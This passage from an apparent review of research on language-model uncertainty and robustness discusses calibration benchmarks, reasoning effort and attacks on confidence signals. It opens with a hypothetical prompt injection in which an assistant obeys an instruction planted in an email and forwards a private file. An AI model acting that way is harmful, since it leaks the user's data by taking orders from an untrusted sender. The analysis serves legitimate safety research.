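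Such an attack can succeed without any uncertainty about facts. Suppose an assistant summarises an email that contains a planted instruction to forward a private file, and it forwards the file. Its summary may be accurate and its probabilities well calibrated. Its mistake was to treat the sender as someone entitled to give it orders, and there is no reason to expect a measure of factual uncertainty to rise when that happens. Obadinma and Zhu adapted methods from research on harmful requests, but they measured confidence in answers to exam-style questions. Sadi and colleagues found that models gave safety warnings just as often to people who claimed to be experts, but their study used only harmless questions. Neither result shows whether better uncertainty estimates would stop a model from complying.

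### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). Some of the improvement may come from higher accuracy instead of better calibration. Training models to reason can also make them worse at declining questions that have no proper answer, according to AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues.

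There is less evidence on robustness, because ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not attack the questions. Obadinma and Zhu included prompts that told the model to think step by step, and its stated confidence remained vulnerable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had three of their models write out their reasoning, which gave typical answers of 77 to 97 tokens. The fourth model was not asked to reason and typically gave answers of about 25 tokens. The attack pushed the token-probability signal below chance on all four. Two kinds of probe stayed above chance on two of the models, with AUROCs of 58% to 62%, but training in reasoning did not explain which models these were. It is plausible that more reasoning improves calibration, but neither experiment tested whether it improves robustness, because neither compared one model's answers under attack at different levels of reasoning effort.
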